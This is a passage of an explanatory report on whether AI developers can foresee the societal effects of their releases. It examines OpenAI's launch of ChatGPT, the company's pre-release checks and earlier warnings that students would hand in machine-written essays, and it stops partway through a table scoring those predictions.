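# Can AI developers anticipate the societal effects of their releases? ChatGPT and university assessment

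## What would it mean to anticipate a societal effect?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. A user types a question or instruction into a web page and gets back fluent prose, including whole university essays. Within weeks, universities found that an essay written at home no longer showed what a student could do.

A societal effect is a change in how institutions or large groups of people behave, such as the change in university assessment after ChatGPT's release. Developers, also called labs, are the companies that train and release general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They choose when to release a model and who can use it, and universities, schools and employers then have to cope with the effects. How much of this can a developer foresee? ChatGPT is a useful case because its effect was fast and easy to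 describe, and because people are tempted to conclude either that nobody could have known or that OpenAI must have known.

### GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict the next word from a very large amount of text. Given the opening of a passage, it adds a likely continuation piece by piece, and it can produce a whole essay this way. OpenAI first described its model GPT-3 in May 2020. *MIT Technology Review* reported in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* that the model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3.5 is a series of successor models trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. AIwire (2022) noted that OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT appeared.

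OpenAI made ChatGPT by taking a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022 and training it further on conversations. According to the launch post (OpenAI, 2022), human trainers wrote sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to push the model towards replies that people preferred. The extra training is needed because predicting the next word is "only a proxy" for what people want from a model, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on ChatGPT's sibling InstructGPT. Given an essay title, ChatGPT writes the essay, whereas a model without this training might list more essay titles. The paper also notes that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse.

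Access changed as much as the model did. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outsiders in June 2020 through a programming interface (API), which let their software send text to the model and get text back. People had to request access, and OpenAI reviewed each product built on the API before it could go live, considering who would use it and how open-ended it was (OpenAI, 2020). The company wrote that it was starting with a private trial because "we can't anticipate all of the possible consequences of this technology". It later dropped the waiting list and let programmers sign up directly, according to Changelog's *OpenAI’s API is now open (goodbye, waitlist)*. By then, a determined student could probably have used GPT-3 to write an essay, but few students look for tools made for programmers.

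ChatGPT was a free web page where users could ask the model for anything. They used it directly rather than through another company's product, so there was no such product to review. In 2020 OpenAI had identified applications that turn arbitrary prompts into large amounts of text as especially open to misuse, and ChatGPT closely fits that description. According to *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, an overview by the commentator Thompson (2022), GPT-3 took up to two years to gain a million subscribed users, while ChatGPT reached its first million users in five days.

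### What a take-home essay is meant to prove

A student writes a take-home essay over days or weeks, without supervision, in answer to a set question. The marker infers from the finished text that the student did the reading, selected the relevant evidence and built an argument from it. Universities also hope that students learn from writing the essay, but it is useful as assessment only to the extent that the marker's inference is reliable.

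The inference held because a student who could not write the essay had few other ways to get one. Copying from a book or a website left matching passages that a marker or a plagiarism checker could find, and a ghostwriter charged money and took time. Some students cheated anyway, so the inference was never certain. A language model produces new text for free in about a minute, and there is no single source to match it against. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper introducing GPT-3, already acknowledged that the model made machine text harder to tell from human writing.

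Invented figures can illustrate the loss. Suppose that half of a class of 100 has mastered the subject, and that 90% of those students hand in a competent essay, compared with 10% of the others. A marker who reads a competent essay can then be 90% confident that its author has mastered the subject. If a chatbot raises the 10% to 60%, the students who have mastered the subject still hand in 45 competent essays, but the others hand in 30, and the marker's confidence falls to 60%. If the others reach 90% as well, it falls to 50%, the same as before the marker read the essay. Honest students also lose, because nothing in their essays distinguishes them from students who relied on the chatbot.

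### A bad answer, a misuse and a societal effect

If a student revising for an exam asks ChatGPT for the year of a treaty and gets the wrong one, that is a harmful output, a fault in a single answer. OpenAI warned users in its launch post to expect such "plausible-sounding but incorrect" replies. If another student asks for 2,000 words on the treaty and hands them in as her own, that is misuse by one person, though the text may be excellent. If the history department then stops setting take-home essays because it can no longer trust any of them, that is a societal effect, because it also changes how students who have never used ChatGPT are assessed.

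*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the evidence, divides the risks of general-purpose AI in a similar way, into malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks. This scheme is widely used, but student essays fit it awkwardly. The report's glossary defines malicious use as intentional harm, and students who submit ChatGPT's essays usually intend none. The essays aren't a malfunction either, because the department's problem gets worse as they get better, so a developer can't reduce it by correcting individual faulty answers.

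Researchers at Google DeepMind (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) argue in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* for examining what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and what happens to the wider institutions around it. For essays, a researcher would first find out whether the model can write one that passes, then how many students hand in such essays, and then how universities respond. The answers are connected, but a developer cannot work out the second and third from the first alone.

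Most of what developers do before a release is evaluation, which means testing a model. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover a system's potential impacts as well as its capabilities and weaknesses. But Weidinger and colleagues found in 2023 that, in practice, safety evaluation consisted mainly of capability tests. In red teaming, a form of evaluation, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that the developer finds the faults before the public does. The developer then describes the tests, risks and safeguards in a system card published with the model. A red-teamer who gets a model to give instructions for a crime has clearly found a fault, but the same person might take a sound essay on the causes of the First World War as a sign that the model works.

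### Five checks

Whether OpenAI anticipated ChatGPT's effect on university assessment is really several questions. A developer might know that an effect was possible without knowing how large it would be, or might know both and tell nobody. This report uses five checks to separate these questions.

1. Named: did anyone describe the effect before the release, specifically enough to turn out wrong? "AI will transform education" fails. "Students will hand in machine-written essays and teachers will not be able to tell" passes.
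2. Sized: did anyone estimate how many students, courses or universities it would touch?
3. Dated: did anyone estimate when it would arrive?
4. Warned: did the people affected hear about it in time to prepare? For a university, that means before it has set the term's coursework.
5. Changed: did the developer delay, restrict or alter the release because of it?

Anyone can write down what effect they expect, how large it will be or when it will happen. A warning has to reach the right people, and only the developer can change the release. These steps don't have to happen in order. For example, OpenAI restricted access to GPT-3 in 2020 partly because it could not name everything that might go wrong.

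Naming an effect in advance may do little to prepare people for it, as junk email shows. Postel (1975), in *On the Junk Mail Problem*, a short memo to fellow engineers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, pointed out that a computer on the network had to read every message that arrived and could not refuse any, so a flood of unwanted mail could take up its time and crowd out its users. The memo gave no estimate of how much junk would come, or when. Its readers were engineers, and most of the people who would later receive junk email did not yet have email. Postel sketched two ways the network might block a sender, and left the choice as "an open issue". In May 1978 a marketer at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation sent the first spam, an advertisement for a new machine, and it got through. Junk later made up as much as 90% of all email, according to the Computer History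 Museum's *What Happened on May 3rd*.

Alexander Fleming anticipated more about penicillin. His Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (Fleming, 1945), explained how drug resistance arises: too small a dose leaves some microbes alive and makes them resistant. In his example, a man takes too little penicillin for a sore throat and passes the resistant strain to his wife, who dies of it. Fleming made the warning public and added advice ("If you use penicillin, use enough"). But he didn't estimate the scale of the problem, his only indication of timing was "The time may come", and large American factories were already producing the drug.

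### Hindsight, and why the date on a document matters

The way Postel's memo was later described is a reason to be careful about old predictions. His main worry was a "malfunctioning Host", a broken computer that sends too much, though he also allowed for senders who are "simply annoying". The memo does not mention advertisers. A writer on the internet-industry site CircleID (2008) credited him with "predicting the rise of local blacklists and rate limiting", but Postel had only proposed measures of that kind, without forecasting that anyone would adopt them.

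People who know that an event happened tend to believe it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, distinguishes three forms. A person may misremember an earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"), see the event as inevitable ("it had to happen"), or overrate their own foresight ("I knew it would happen").

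*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) reports an early experiment that measured the misremembering directly. In 1972 Fischhoff and Beyth asked students in Israel to estimate the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's visit to China, such as a meeting with Mao, and fifteen of his visit to the Soviet Union. Some time after each trip, they asked the same students, without notice, to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened. After only two weeks, 67% did. The opposite tendency, to remember giving lower probabilities to events they thought had not happened, was much weaker.

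Many later studies found the bias in other settings, from courtrooms to medical diagnosis, but its strength is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists three attempts to replicate a companion experiment that Fischhoff published in 1975. One, with 890 participants, succeeded and two failed. Fischhoff's retrospective on the field, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them to reconstruct what they saw at the time might help.

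Hindsight could distort people's memories of what they expected from ChatGPT in either direction. According to Roese and Vohs, people who felt in control of something that went badly tend to claim they could not have foreseen it, which spares them blame, while bystanders tend to claim they knew it would happen. They offer this as one way to reconcile conflicting studies, so it is a tendency at most. It is still a reason to be equally wary of OpenAI employees who remember being astonished and professors who remember warning everyone.

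A text written before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 records what people expected at the time, however their memories may have changed since. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which records a discussion of models like GPT-3, appeared 21 months before the release. It lists education among the areas likely to be affected, through "changes to the essay writing process".

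Old documents mislead in a different way. Someone who searches them today knows to look for "essay" and skips the pages about dangers that turned out to matter less. The broader-impacts section of the GPT-3 paper, for instance, focuses on deliberate misuse and bias. A prediction found through such a search shows that people could name the effect, but it takes more work to establish whether the effect stood out among the other worries of the time. Roese and Vohs find that the most consistently effective remedy for hindsight bias is to explain how a different outcome could have happened. In November 2022, one could imagine ChatGPT attracting a few thousand curious programmers and then fading, or causing most of its trouble through fake news.

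### What one case can show

We can't tell from a single case how often developers anticipate the effects of their releases. ChatGPT is famous partly because its effect on universities was so large and quick, so choosing it means studying a conspicuous surprise. If a developer foresaw an effect and prevented it, there may be little evidence left to find. We also can't learn much from this case about slow effects, which may build up for years before anyone connects them with a release.

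A single case can still refute the sweeping claim that "nobody could have known", because one clear forecast of the essay problem, written before the release, is enough to disprove it. Showing that OpenAI knew would require a record that people there had seen the forecast and taken it seriously. Readers can also use the case to trace the steps from the model to the person marking an essay, and see where someone could have asked a question but did not. Finding out how often developers miss such steps would require studying other releases.

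## What did OpenAI expect and check before it released ChatGPT?

OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a minor release. People who worked on it have described the decision in interviews, on podcasts and in court, and they agree on this even though their accounts differ on other points. Nearly all the checks they describe were of the quality of the model's answers.

### The decision to release

A team at OpenAI began building the chatbot in early 2022 to improve the company's language models, because conversations give constant feedback on whether replies are useful. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), a *Fortune* profile of the company, reports that the first testers were unenthusiastic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kahn that the testers weren't sure what to talk to it about. The company turned to chatbots for particular professions but had trouble with those too, partly because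 it lacked suitable training data. It then went back to the general chatbot. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told *Forbes*, in an interview that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes.

In mid-November an executive told staff to release the chatbot in two weeks. Kevin Roose reported this in a February 2023 *New York Times* column, reprinted in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023). Until then OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4, a much stronger model, in early 2023, along with a few chatbots. According to Roose's anonymous sources, the plan changed because some executives feared that a rival would upstage them by releasing a chatbot first, and because releasing an older model quickly would bring in feedback that could improve GPT-4.

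Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, gave only the second kind of reason in *Nick Turley*, a 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast. Volunteers had spent a couple of months building specialised tools, such as a bot that joined meetings, but the people who tried them kept wanting to use them for something else. So the team decided to release something open-ended and see what people did with it. Turley set a deadline of ten days. He expected to look at the data from ChatGPT after the holidays and then "wind it down". Kahn mentions another possible motive, that OpenAI was raising money at the time, though the company called the timing a coincidence.

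These motives are compatible, and all were reasons to release quickly, but outsiders can't tell which mattered most. If OpenAI had kept to its earlier plan, the public would still have had a chatbot within months, and probably a better one, so the November decision mostly affected when universities would have to deal with chatbots.

Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on a company podcast (OpenAI, 2025) that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, asked the model ten hard questions the night before ChatGPT's launch and found about five of the answers acceptable. Staff then debated whether to go ahead. According to Chen, they worried that the model might not be good enough for anyone to care.

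### How many users staff expected

OpenAI called the release a "research preview". *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) is an interview with four of ChatGPT's makers in *MIT Technology Review*. One of them, Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the label meant an early look at a more polished version of two-year-old technology, and a chance to fix some of its flaws with the public's help. On launch day Sam Altman, the chief executive, called ChatGPT "an early demo" on Twitter.

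Some OpenAI employees ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to one unnamed employee. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel cited that employee a year later in *The Atlantic*, in a passage that Willison reposted. Tech Policy Press reports that their article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days, ten times the highest guess. Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", Kahn reports.

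The gap kept widening. ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months, according to Roose's sources. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considers that figure more reliable than the better-known 100 million, which came from a company that estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions.

The low guesses were reasonable given the record of earlier chatbots. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and Meta had withdrawn another language model, Galactica, after three days. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that so many general chatbots had failed that "the odds were stacked against us". GPT-3.5 had been available to programmers for months without causing a sensation, and OpenAI's own staff were so used to their models that they found ChatGPT a little dull.

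OpenAI's staff also took some time to believe the usage numbers. Turley remembers thinking on the first day that the usage dashboard was broken, and on the third that the craze would soon die off. Andrew Mayne, who hosts OpenAI's podcast, recalls Altman telling the staff Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, that interest would fade. So for most of December, OpenAI seems to have expected ChatGPT's use to shrink, although it was the company best placed to warn universities about the scale of that use.

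### The checks

Heaven's interviewees described five kinds of check.

| Check | What staff said about it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming by staff | "Everybody at OpenAI" tried to break the model | Ways to provoke a bad answer |
| Red teaming by outsiders | External groups did the same | Ways to provoke a bad answer |
| Early access | Trusted users tried it and gave feedback | Faults that willing users notice |
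| Beta testing | Testers used earlier versions for a few months and liked them | Whether people enjoy the product |
| Evaluations | "Limited" tests of factuality and safety | Whether it does worse than existing models |

John Schulman, another co-founder, said the team worried most about factuality because the model tended to make things up. Other models with the same fault were already available, so the team decided that ChatGPT would be ready if it did better than those models. In the tests, it seemed "a bit more factual and safe", and OpenAI went ahead. None of the four gave a score, said how many people took part or named the outside groups. Heaven adds that the team prepared as it had for earlier models, since it had built ChatGPT with the same techniques.

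OpenAI's launch post reflects the same concerns. Besides false answers, it listed four limitations: rephrasing a question could change the answer, the model was wordy and overused certain phrases, it guessed what ambiguous questions meant instead of asking for clarification, and it sometimes followed harmful instructions or showed bias. These are all faults in individual answers. The post doesn't mention students, teachers, essays or schools.

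OpenAI asked users to help it find problems it had missed by reporting harmful outputs and "novel risks", and offered up to $500 in API credits as a contest prize. But the feedback form was inside ChatGPT, so a lecturer who was marking essays written by ChatGPT but had never opened the site would have had no reason to see it.

### Why the team saw no new risk

"We didn't think of this model as a completely new risk," Agarwal told Heaven. Put together, the interviewees' remarks make an argument in five steps:

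1. Outside programmers had been able to use the same basic models through the API for almost a year.
2. Those models had proved "already safe enough" in use.
3. ChatGPT produced some unwanted outputs in testing, but GPT-3.5 also produced all of them.
4. ChatGPT refused many bad requests and did slightly better on factuality and safety.
5. Releasing it would therefore add little or no risk.

Comparing ChatGPT's answers with GPT-3.5's makes sense when the harm comes from a few determined people. A criminal with enough skill to use the API could already have asked GPT-3.5 for help with malicious code, so a chat page gave that person little that was new.

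The harm to take-home essays comes from use by large numbers of ordinary students, and the fifth step doesn't follow from the other four for that kind of harm. A year on the API had shown what happened when programmers and their products' customers used the model, but this was poor evidence about how the general public would use it. The third step also counts only unwanted outputs, so it leaves out good essays.

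Schulman came close to identifying the missing factor when he explained ChatGPT's success. He said its raw abilities hardly differed from those of earlier models on standard benchmarks, but it was "more accessible and usable", which the team had worked to achieve. They seem to have considered how ease of use would determine whether people liked the product, but not how it could change the risks. Agarwal also said that the risk "felt fine" for a research preview, but that label did not limit who could use ChatGPT or how many people did.

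Even if the team had considered the number of users, its own forecast would have misled it. Suppose, with invented proportions, that a fifth of ChatGPT's users are students, spread evenly over 20,000 universities. With 100,000 users, the top guess in the betting pool, each university would have one student using ChatGPT. No department would change its coursework for one student, so a careful analyst who trusted the forecast would have told universities not to worry. With 30 million users, each university would have 300. To do better, OpenAI would have had to ask what would happen if the forecast were wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, which was a reasonable question about a free product with open sign-up.

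### Who heard about the launch beforehand

Hao and Warzel wrote that many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Other safety staff were involved. Jan Leike, who led the team working on making models do what their users want, described the testing to Heaven, and OpenAI's launch post credits both him and Agarwal. Hao and Warzel's account is hard to reconcile with Leike's statement that "everybody" at the company tried to break the model. OpenAI had around 375 employees early the next year, by Altman's count. Some may have tested the model without knowing when it would go public, or Leike may have been speaking loosely.

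The evidence is firmer on what OpenAI's directors other than Altman, Brockman and Sutskever knew about the release. Helen Toner, one of them, said on a podcast in May 2024 that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She repeated the claim under oath in a video deposition, which the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI saw in May 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Robertson, Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for *The Verge*, reported that she said she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed.

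Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified at the same trial that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". Her evidence needs more caution than Toner's. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports that OpenAI's lawyer repeatedly confronted her with differences between her testimony and her earlier deposition. Toner has her own quarrel with OpenAI, since she voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and lost her seat when he returned. But both women say the company did not tell them about the launch in advance.

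OpenAI's new board responded to Toner and another former director in *The Economist* at the end of May 2024. The Star covered the exchange in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). Bret Taylor, the chair, and his fellow director Larry Summers rejected the former directors' account of events at the company. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, on a model that had already been available for more than eight months, but they did not say that the old board had known about the release beforehand.

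That is the "no new risk" argument again, now used to explain why the launch was too minor to report to the board. Many companies would not tell their directors about a small demo. But if executives report only the releases they expect to matter, the board will not hear about those whose importance the executives underestimate. Nobody has shown that the outside directors would have thought of universities, or delayed the launch, if they had known about it.

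### "Very hard to foresee"

Leike defended OpenAI's approach most directly, telling Heaven that "it is very hard to foresee everything that will actually happen" once a system is in use. He added that developers should still deal in advance with the problems they do anticipate. Turley goes further, arguing that a developer has to release an AI product to find out what it can do and what people want from it.

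Leike is right that developers can't foresee "everything", but it was easy to imagine that students would use ChatGPT to write essays. Kahn lists homework among the uses people found for ChatGPT in its first 24 hours. By then OpenAI had also been testing GPT-4 for months, a model that Roose describes as "stunningly good at writing essays". Leike was talking mainly about jailbreaks, the tricks users find to get round a model's safeguards. His defence works better there because users keep inventing new jailbreaks, whereas they needed no trick to get an essay from ChatGPT.

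Hindsight may have coloured all of these recollections, and they conflict on details. Brockman remembered lukewarm testers, while Schulman said that testers had liked the product and Fedus said that a private trial had given the team confidence. The low expectations are still well supported, because Altman's tweet and the launch post date from launch day. OpenAI also hadn't prepared for heavy traffic, as it probably would have if it had privately expected millions of users. Users in Japan crashed the site within hours, according to *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), and Turley recalls running out of processors and database connections.

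There is much less evidence about whether anyone on the team thought of schools. New York City's school system had already banned ChatGPT when Heaven's interview appeared in March 2023. In the interview, Schulman said he had underestimated how much people would care about the chatbot's politics, and his colleagues talked about bias, jailbreaks and invented facts. None of the four mentioned students in the published version, but Heaven had edited the conversation for length, so they may have discussed students in a part that was cut.

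## Had anyone predicted the effect on student essays?

OpenAI's researchers listed fraudulent student essays as a possible misuse in May 2020, thirty months before ChatGPT. People outside the company then worked out how such essays would affect assessment, and by the summer of 2022 some were urging universities to change it. Neither group estimated how many students would hand in such essays.

### GPT-2 and the fear of fake news

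OpenAI announced GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, in February 2019 and at first withheld the full version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, posting abusive or faked content on social media, and sending spam or phishing messages. It did not list cheating at school, though one of the samples OpenAI chose to show off the model was a homework assignment on the American Civil War. The sample reads "like a real C-student's paper", according to KDnuggets' *Examining the Transformer Architecture* (2019), an early review on a data-science site.

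Over the next nine months OpenAI tried a staged release of GPT-2, which it had trained in four sizes. The smallest model, with 124 million parameters, came out in February, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that the delay let OpenAI study each model's effects before releasing a stronger one, and gave the public time to become more sceptical of what they read.

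OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger GPT-2 models. A group at Cornell University found that readers rated hand-picked news stories from the two largest models about as credible as real *New York Times* articles. A group at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use GPT-2, one at the University of Oregon looked for bias in its output, and one at the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text the model had written. None of the four projects was about education, though the Cornell experiment would have tested the effect on coursework if it had used essays and markers.

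Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential misusers into three tiers by skill: people with few skills or resources, people able to build a malicious product, and well-funded groups, such as government-sponsored ones. They expected all three to want money, political influence or chaos. A student with an essay due would belong in the lowest tier by skill, but has none of those motives.

In one respect, Solaiman and colleagues were more perceptive than the ChatGPT team three years later. GPT-2 took some effort to steer, so they reasoned that someone would eventually build a public interface for producing text in bulk. They wrote that easy-to-use interfaces can enable misuse by "otherwise unskilled actors". They considered this a substantial threat, though it was "hard to predict exactly when it might occur". OpenAI began to offer such an interface seven months later, when it opened the GPT-3 API.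 So the company had recognised that ease of use could create a risk, but the ChatGPT team left this out of its argument for "no new risk".

They also came close to predicting the essay problem when they discussed detection. They expected more online platforms to track how a text was written, such as how long the author took, because software might not recognise machine-written text from the words alone. They gave "the education system" as an example of where this might matter.

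### Four words in the GPT-3 paper

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed "fraudulent academic essay writing" among six examples of harmful activities that a powerful language model could assist. The others, also in Section 6.1, were misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, and pretexting, which means inventing a story to get information out of someone. The paper explained that many of these activities need a person who can write well, and that a model that writes well removes that obstacle. This explanation fits what happened with essays well, because students no longer had to pay a ghostwriter.

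The authors then considered who might misuse the model, using a method from computer security. They monitored forums where users discuss misinformation, malware and computer fraud to learn about people with low or moderate skills, and consulted professional threat analysts about state-backed groups. The authors found little experimentation and no successful misuse since the first months after GPT-2, and concluded that the threat from the less skilled groups was "not immediate". The analysis doesn't mention students, who were unlikely to post on those forums and whom threat analysts had no reason to track.

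The paper also considers what would make a language model worth using for these groups, and here too essays differ from propaganda. It describes a hypothetical disinformation bot that writes coherently 99% of the time. Someone still has to find the other 1%, which limits how large the operation can grow. If the bot posts 100,000 messages a day, for example, a person would have to check all of them to catch 1,000 bad ones. A student needs only one essay and can read it in ten minutes, replacing whatever makes no sense. A model too unreliable for mass propaganda could therefore already be good enough for coursework.

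Sandhini Agarwal and Ilya Sutskever were both among the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors. Agarwal later said that the ChatGPT team had not seen the model as a completely new risk, and Sutskever tested ChatGPT the night before its launch. They may not have written the list or remembered it in 2022, but OpenAI can't say that the idea had never occurred to anyone there.

### OpenAI's rules and its review of 2022

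OpenAI also seems to have banned academic cheating before it released ChatGPT, in its rules for companies that built products on the API. In *Questions on Usage Guidelines*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, a programmer quotes a list of disallowed applications that includes "plagiarism, academic dishonesty". According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the rules were called "Usage guidelines" from November 2021 until they became part of a new set of policies in February 2023. Most of that period was before ChatGPT's launch, so the programmer was probably quoting rules that predate it.

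Such a rule could stop a company from selling an essay-writing service, because OpenAI reviewed products before they went live. It could do little to stop a student who opened an account and typed an essay title into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. OpenAI was also relaxing its reviews. From 25 October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for approval, and from 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT's release, they no longer had to register their applications. OpenAI relied on monitoring for violations instead. Its current policy, in force since 20 November 2026, still forbids academic dishonesty.

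In March 2022, eight OpenAI employees reviewed two years of the API in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*. The group included Agarwal and Jan Leike, who would also work on ChatGPT. They reported that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, including in ways that the company "either didn't anticipate" or hadn't expected to be so common. Their examples were spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. They didn't mention students or essays, though cheating by students would have been a good example of a misuse that OpenAI had anticipated but not expected to be common.

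The employees did explain how the fear of propaganda had shaped the product. Earlier influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) had used long misleading articles written by hand, so OpenAI limited how much text its model could produce at once. A pilot study then suggested that the limits did little to reduce policy violations, and the employees came to think that short posts might be the greater danger. Strict limits would also have hindered anyone generating an essay, but the employees judged them only as a defence against the misuse they had in mind. By mid-2022 a Playground user could request about 3,000 words at a time, more than enough for most coursework.

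OpenAI also brought in outside experts on propaganda, co-organising a workshop on influence operations in October 2021 that led to a published report in January 2023. OpenAI's review describes no comparable workshop on education, though it includes a plan to study how the company's code-writing models affect jobs and a call for outside researchers to take part. OpenAI was thus willing to study societal effects with outsiders, but it chose to study propaganda and employment.

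Starting with propaganda was reasonable. A government that used a language model to interfere in an election could do more damage than a student who cheated on an essay, and governments had run influence operations before. But a developer that ranks dangers by severity may neglect a milder one that is nearly certain to happen, and only OpenAI could tell universities what it was seeing on its own system.

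### Warnings from outside the company

Academics had started to worry about GPT-2 and plagiarism by 2019, according to the literature review in *Plagiarism in the age of massive Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT-3)* (Dehouche, 2021). Dehouche, who taught at Mahidol University in Thailand, used GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the model and was "all but a backdoor" to it. He asked for a short academic essay on the *keiretsu*, Japan's networks of allied companies, as well as a speech and an opinion piece. A plagiarism checker passed all three as original. He had the model rewrite about one sentence in ten because it was nonsensical or repetitive, so it took little work to get round the unreliability that OpenAI had counted on.

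Dehouche quoted OpenAI's list of misuses, including the four words about essays, so at least one university teacher had read them. He argued that the usual definition of plagiarism, presenting someone else's work as one's own, no longer fitted text that a model had assembled from the work of countless authors. He also accused academics of "present tardiness" in dealing with the problem. But his main concern was the integrity of publishing and authorship, and he did not predict what would happen to coursework.

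In February 2021 the education website EduRef asked professors to grade essays by GPT-3 and by people without telling them that a machine had written any. *Automated Essay Writing* (Sharples, 2022) reports that GPT-3 failed creative writing but got a C in research methods, where the human writers got a B and a D, and a B minus in law, where they ranged from A minus to F. The test was small, and according to The Decoder's *Auto-essay*, EduRef had lightly edited GPT-3's essays and submitted the better of two versions. But a student could have done the same, so the results were a fair indication that GPT-3 could pass.

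Mike Sharples, of the Open University in Britain, made the most complete forecast. In May 2022 he posted a Twitter thread about essays written by GPT-3, which drew 43,000 engagements. He expanded it into a journal article, published online on 2 August. The article includes a short essay on learning styles that GPT-3 wrote at the first attempt. The essay looks competent, but GPT-3 had invented its main source, and two plagiarism checkers rated the text over 95% original. Sharples wrote that such systems "democratise cheating". Essay mills, which sell coursework to order, charged up to £400 for a twenty-page essay, while he put the cost of one from GPT-3 at around 50 US cents.

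Sharples also predicted how institutions would react, which neither OpenAI nor Dehouche had done. He expected them to "ignore, resist, then belatedly accommodate" the new tools, as they had with pocket calculators and mobile phones. He thought trying to detect machine-written essays with software would probably be futile. He suggested that an education system that grades students by their written work "may have reached its apotheosis", meaning it could only decline from there. He recommended assignments that a model could not easily complete, such as a report on the student's own research project followed by a critical reflection on the teacher's feedback.

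Other writers took up the subject during 2022, some of them in publications for teachers. Crawford (2022) wrote in *AI writing has entered a new dimension*, published on a New Zealand news site in May, that teachers would probably feel the effects first. In July, Sharples and Pérez y Pérez (2022) published the warning in *Times Higher Education*, a magazine for university staff, under the title *Original essays written in seconds*. Education Week (2022), which covers American schools, reported in August that GPT-3 could write a whole essay and that anyone could try it for free.

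The warning reached at least one university's own teaching unit. Danny Liu of the University of Sydney, prompted partly by Sharples's thread, had GPT-3 write most of *Assessment and integrity in the age of essay-writing artificial intelligence*, an article for the university's teaching staff. GPT-3's text included the remark that "it is hard to see how the essay could survive". An editor's note, written by people, endorsed the article's main message, that academics should be "proactive in exploring new ways of teaching, learning, and assessing". The article is undated, but it discusses GPT-3 without mentioning ChatGPT, which suggests that it came out before ChatGPT's launch.

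By autumn 2022, journalists were describing the cheating as already under way. *A.I. Is Making It Easier Than Ever for Students to Cheat* (Peritz, 2022), published in *Slate* in September, said machine-written text was "probably already burrowing into America's classrooms". In October, *Students Are Using AI to Write Their Papers* (Woodcock, 2022), published on Vice's technology site, Motherboard, included interviews with two students. One, a first-year biochemist, used OpenAI's tools for most homework and said it now took 20 minutes instead of two hours. The other had generated an entire essay in the last year of high school and lost marks only for not citing outside sources. Both used pseudonyms, so their accounts are hard to check. OpenAI did not comment in time for publication. *Incident 339* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI harms, gives an estimated start date for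 the cheating of 15 September 2022, eleven weeks before ChatGPT's release.

The forecast with the clearest date appeared on OpenAI's forum. In *My Biggest 2022 Prediction*, a user called bakztfuture wrote that GPT-3 would "take over schools and college campuses". The thread is undated, but its title suggests it was posted in late 2021 or early 2022. The user named the wrong product, and the prediction came true only in December 2022, if at all. Another user pointed out that "a whole bunch of undergrads" could now sign up and write essays in the Playground, and that OpenAI would probably have rejected a product that did the same thing. It isn't known whether anyone at OpenAI read the thread.

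### How the predictions score

The table applies the five checks to the main documents. A dash means that the writer had no power over the release.

| Source | Named | Sized | Dated | Warned | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and colleagues, 2019 | Only a hint about education | No | No | The public, about fake text in general | Release delayed, for fear of disinformation |
| GPT-3 paper, 2020 | The misuse | No | No | In four words | No change tied to essays |
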